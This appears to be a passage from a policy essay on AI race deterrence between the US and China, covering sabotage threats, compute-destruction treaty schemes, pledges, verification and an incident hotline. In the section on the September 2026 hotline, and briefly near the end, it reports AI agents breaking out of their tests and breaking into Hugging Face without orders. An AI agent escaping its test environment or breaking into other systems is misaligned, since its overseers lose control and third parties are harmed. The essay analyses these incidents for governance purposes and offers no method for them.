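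Attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike also led Saddam Hussein to pursue nuclear weapons in secret and with far more determination than before. Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but this did not end the dispute, and they attacked the country again in February 2026.

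None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so the record is a poor guide to what the United States and China would do about each other's AI. It does give some reason to think they would hesitate.

### The Indian and Pakistani agreement

India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. After Israel's strike on Iraq, Pakistan feared that India would attack its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, made this promise orally in December 1985. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed a written version on December 31, 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

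The agreement bars each country from taking part, directly or indirectly, in any action meant to damage a nuclear installation in the other. Every January 1, each gives the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude. The agreement does not provide for inspections. When the two countries first exchanged lists in 1992, each reportedly suspected the other of leaving something out. They have exchanged lists every year since, including on January 1, 2026.

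The promise has survived several military crises. The two countries fought in Kargil in 1999, their armies faced each other across the border for most of 2002, and they exchanged air strikes in 2019. In May 2025 they fought for four days, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had also struck a suspected weapons store in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation.

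It is much harder to show that the agreement caused this restraint. By 1991 both countries could probably have built nuclear weapons quickly, so a country that attacked the other's nuclear sites would have risked worse retaliation than an attack on its own sites. Bombing a working reactor near the border could also spread radioactive material into the attacker's own country. India and Pakistan promised not to do something that both already had strong reasons to avoid, which is probably why the promise has lasted.

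The agreement's practical value is more modest. Military planners can't hit a listed site out of ignorance, and a government could signal that it was preparing for something terrible by refusing to hand over its list. Neither government has done so, even in the worst years. But the agreement does little about ambiguity. It doesn't prohibit attacks on air bases, and officers in a nearby nuclear headquarters can't know during an attack whether the next missile is meant for them.

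### Using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that the fear of preventive attack could keep the peace between states competing in AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Every state can foresee this, so none should try. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because an AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect.

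For the threat to work, four things have to be true:

1. Leaders believe that a rival with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could do what it liked with them.
2. They would notice an attempt to build it early enough to act.
3. Sabotage would set the project back long enough to matter.
4. They would go through with it despite the risk of retaliation.

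Not everyone accepts that superintelligence would be so decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, and the view of others that spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall et al. also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone has seen one. That disbelief would make a preventive attack less likely but also weaken deterrence, because leaders who don't fear superintelligence won't make credible threats to stop it.

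Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard preventive war as one of the catastrophic risks of racing. They think it is particularly plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, since nobody could hold a country to its promise if it were able to dominate everyone.

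The attempt would also be hard to detect. AI is harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that measures of its capabilities are often wrong. The two sides could therefore disagree about who was ahead, and each might enter a war expecting to win. A government would at first have too little evidence to justify something so drastic, and by the time it had enough, the rival might have finished or copied the model somewhere safe. Defenders of the idea can reply that the biggest AI projects need data centres too large to hide, and that a threat can deter without being certain.

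That reply is reasonable, but the threat still has to be fairly likely to succeed. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance and lose 50 if its rivals stopped it. It will be deterred only if it thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of stopping it. If they have an 80 percent chance of noticing in time, a 60 percent chance of deciding to act and a 70 percent chance of succeeding, their overall chance is only 34 percent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be a little over 87 percent to deter the bid.

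The effects of a successful attack also wouldn't last long, because countries keep adding computing power. If a country's total doubles every year, losing 90 percent of it sets the country back a little over three years, or about two if the total triples every year. A government could recover faster by giving all the surviving computing power to one project, and it would still have the methods its researchers had discovered. A delay of two or three years might be worth a great deal to a rival that expected to be helpless otherwise, but it wouldn't be worth much to one that had to survive a war first.

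Escalation is the most serious objection. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. They cite a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast. They also worry that an AI race could turn into a war in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

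Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose two measures that partly address this problem. States can make clear in advance how they would respond to different provocations, and they can build large data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. But a state that wants others to believe its threat has to prepare to carry it out, and preparations to sabotage a rival look much like preparations to attack it. A policy meant to discourage a bid for dominance could therefore raise each side's estimate of $p$.

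### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, builds a similar threat into a treaty. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself and let each other inspect their data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

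Because computing power keeps growing under this deal, both countries could race with far more of it if the deal collapsed than they had at the start. So each makes its new data centres easy for the other to shut down. The chips might need regular permission from the other country to keep working. The United States might also build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could take over the other's sites without attacking its rival's homeland. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". He wants disabling the other's data centres to be very expensive, so that neither country does it over a tariff, but unlikely to lead to a world war.

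The plan deals with dispersed computing better than the 2025 proposal does, because both governments declare what they have. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive. Kokotajlo points out to people who doubt this that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge data centres that companies already run could do it in months, and the case for a deal would be even stronger.

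Tom Davidson makes the most careful criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, where he compares the accumulated computing power to firewood stacked inside a city. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. Self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. By then, inspectors who needed several days to notice a violation would be too late.

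Davidson's main doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat to shut down the other side's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would keep each side from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own data centres too. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China would have to give up most of its computing power, and eventually most of its factories and robots, to punish it. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. The plan gives China 20 percent of the world's computing power in that year and the United States 35 percent, but China's surviving reserves would be only about a tenth the size of the United States' reserves.

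Kokotajlo accepts that a country might be too afraid of the economic damage to act. He argues that this would happen only if the danger didn't look very great, and that even then the world would have gained several years of slower, more open progress. This is convincing when everyone can see how dangerous a project is, but much less so when the evidence is unclear, because a government would then spend days debating whether to act. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, raises the related problem that it has no procedure for deciding what the two countries will forbid. Without one, a country may not know which actions would trigger the threat, in which case the threat can't deter it.

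As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without asking a human. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one over a decade would be almost 10 percent, with no officer to catch the mistake.

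Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt countries to strike first. That depends on whether a first strike would also destroy the other side's ability to hit back. China could withhold permission from American chips even after losing its own data centres, so an American first strike wouldn't protect American data centres. Striking first would therefore bring little advantage unless one side could secretly disable the other's controls. In that case Friedman would be right, and both sides would have reason to suspect that this was possible.

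The project's members put the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at between 5 and 20 percent. Its most useful feature, a limit on a country's stock of computing power, may work without the rest of the plan. Such a limit would leave less computing power for anyone to race with if an agreement failed. Davidson suggests starting there and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that a new algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be dismantled.

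### What removes the reason to attack

Governments and researchers have proposed remedies for different parts of the problem. The table uses the earlier example, in which striking first is the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds 0.5. The changes to that example are invented to show the direction of each remedy's effect.

| Remedy | What changes | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | being struck costs 7 instead of 10 | 0.80 |
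| Non-attack pledge | striking costs 2 more in lost reputation | 0.75 |
| Shared benefits | mutual restraint is worth 14 instead of 10 | 0.67 |
| Verification and hotlines | the estimate of $p$ | 0.50, as before |

Resilience is the most dependable way to remove a rival's reason to attack first, because a country can build it alone, without trusting anyone. In the Cold War, missile submarines did more than any treaty to remove the reason for a first strike, since an attacker couldn't expect to find them all. For AI, resilience could mean backup systems, better security, and power grids and hospitals that keep working during a cyberattack. It also makes a preventive attack less tempting. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that countries or companies that lose the initial race to advanced AI could still do better later if they manage its risks well. A government that believed this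 would have less reason to risk a war to avoid coming second. However, protection can alarm a rival if it looks like preparation for an attack.

Verification, like reports from embedded evaluators, reassures a rival only if the findings are good, and bad findings could give it a reason to attack. Inspections also reveal where each side's facilities are. If that made a first strike more effective, raising the value of striking alone from 6 to 8, the threshold in the example would fall to 0.33. Verification is therefore safest when combined with an agreed limit and protection for whatever the inspectors see.

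Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures now, which seems sensible even for people who doubt that a deal is coming. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities also make it harder for rivals to pace themselves, so monitoring tools would help with that too.

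Pledges not to attack are easy to make, and they hold best when a violation would be obvious, as the bombing of an Indian reactor would be. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal business secrets by computer. The security firm FireEye saw fewer Chinese break-ins, but the decline had started about a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Sabotage of an AI project would be more like computer theft than like bombing a reactor, because the victim might not know who had done it, or even that it had happened.

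A pledge to leave each other's AI data centres alone would also contradict the two schemes just described, which depend on being able to shut those centres down. The United States and China would have to either promise never to interfere, which would calm fears of a surprise attack but do nothing to stop a bid for dominance, or keep the threat and accept those fears. A pledge that lapsed if one side refused inspection would be a compromise, though the two would then quarrel over what counted as refusal.

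Sharing the benefits of AI most directly reduces the motive for a preventive attack, because a country that expects to do well even if it falls behind has less to fear from the future. But a winner could break a promise to share, so benefits that arrive along the way are more convincing. Kokotajlo's plan calls for publishing research and letting other countries catch up, so China wouldn't have to wait for the United States to share. The drawback for Washington, Davidson warns, is that if such a deal broke down, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today.

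### The hotline of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. Their governments then planned talks on the risks of frontier models for September, before Xi's visit to the United States. These would be the first talks on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). By then AI agents had twice broken out of their tests. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* predicted that the realistic outcome would be a channel for each side to report an incident and be believed. Xi's visit produced roughly such a channel. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China.

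If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack coming from computers in the United States and would have had to guess whether the US government had ordered it.

A phone call helps only if a government that had ordered an attack would be less likely to make it than an innocent one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a break-in is deliberate, above the 50 percent threshold. If an innocent government would always call to report an accident and a guilty one would make the same call half the time, a call lowers the estimate to 43 percent. If a guilty government would always call, the call changes nothing. American officials would be more convincing if they could also send technical records that were hard to fake, or help to stop the agents.

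Older hotlines have a mixed history. The American and Soviet one, agreed in 1963, was useful on June 8, 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American warplanes heading towards the area were going only to investigate. The line between senior Indian and Pakistani officers had existed for decades and did not prevent the fighting in May 2025, but once both sides wanted to stop, the officers settled the ceasefire in a call on it.

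A hotline may not work with China, which has been hard to reach in past crises. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. The two defence ministries later set up a direct telephone link, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take the American defence secretary's call. Beijing may worry that a reliable way to apologise encourages the Americans to take risks. Using the link routinely would help, as with the lists that India and Pakistan exchange, because officials who report minor incidents every month will find it easier to report a major one.

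The hotline can't do much to remove the motive for a preventive attack. If Beijing correctly believed that an American company was about to build something that would leave China helpless, a truthful call from Washington would only confirm it.

### Companies under one law

OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to fear each other in this way, though they have opposed each other in politics and Musk has taken OpenAI to court. If one company sabotaged another's data centre, the police would investigate, the victim could sue, and the people responsible could go to prison. In the example, a penalty of more than 4 for striking makes holding back the better choice, even for a company that is certain its rival will attack. Compensating the victim also makes holding back more attractive. No one can impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

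Companies can still act on the preventive motive legally, by buying a small competitor before it becomes a large one. Some do so only to shut down the competitor's work. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the drug industry takeovers they studied had this purpose. Competition authorities can block these purchases.

Law protects companies less well against accidents, because a penalty can't deter something nobody decided to do. For example, a company's agents might damage a competitor without orders from anyone. The victim could still sue, and the two companies could share incident reports without going through diplomats, so a misunderstanding would be fairly easy to clear up.

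The protection also stops at the border, because an American court can't do much to a Chinese developer that stays in China. Each government may also take its own company's side, as happened in the dispute over distillation. American and Chinese developers are therefore at risk if their governments fear each other, even if the developers themselves have no quarrel. Any sabotage would target their data centres, and they would have no say in whether it was carried out.

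Companies influence those fears. When a company tells investors that its models will soon do most of its research, officials in a rival country can read that too, and may conclude they have less time than they thought. The September hotline also depends on the companies, because Washington can report an accident to Beijing only after the company responsible has noticed it and told the government. After the Hugging Face break-in, the first estimate of how many agents took part was far too low.
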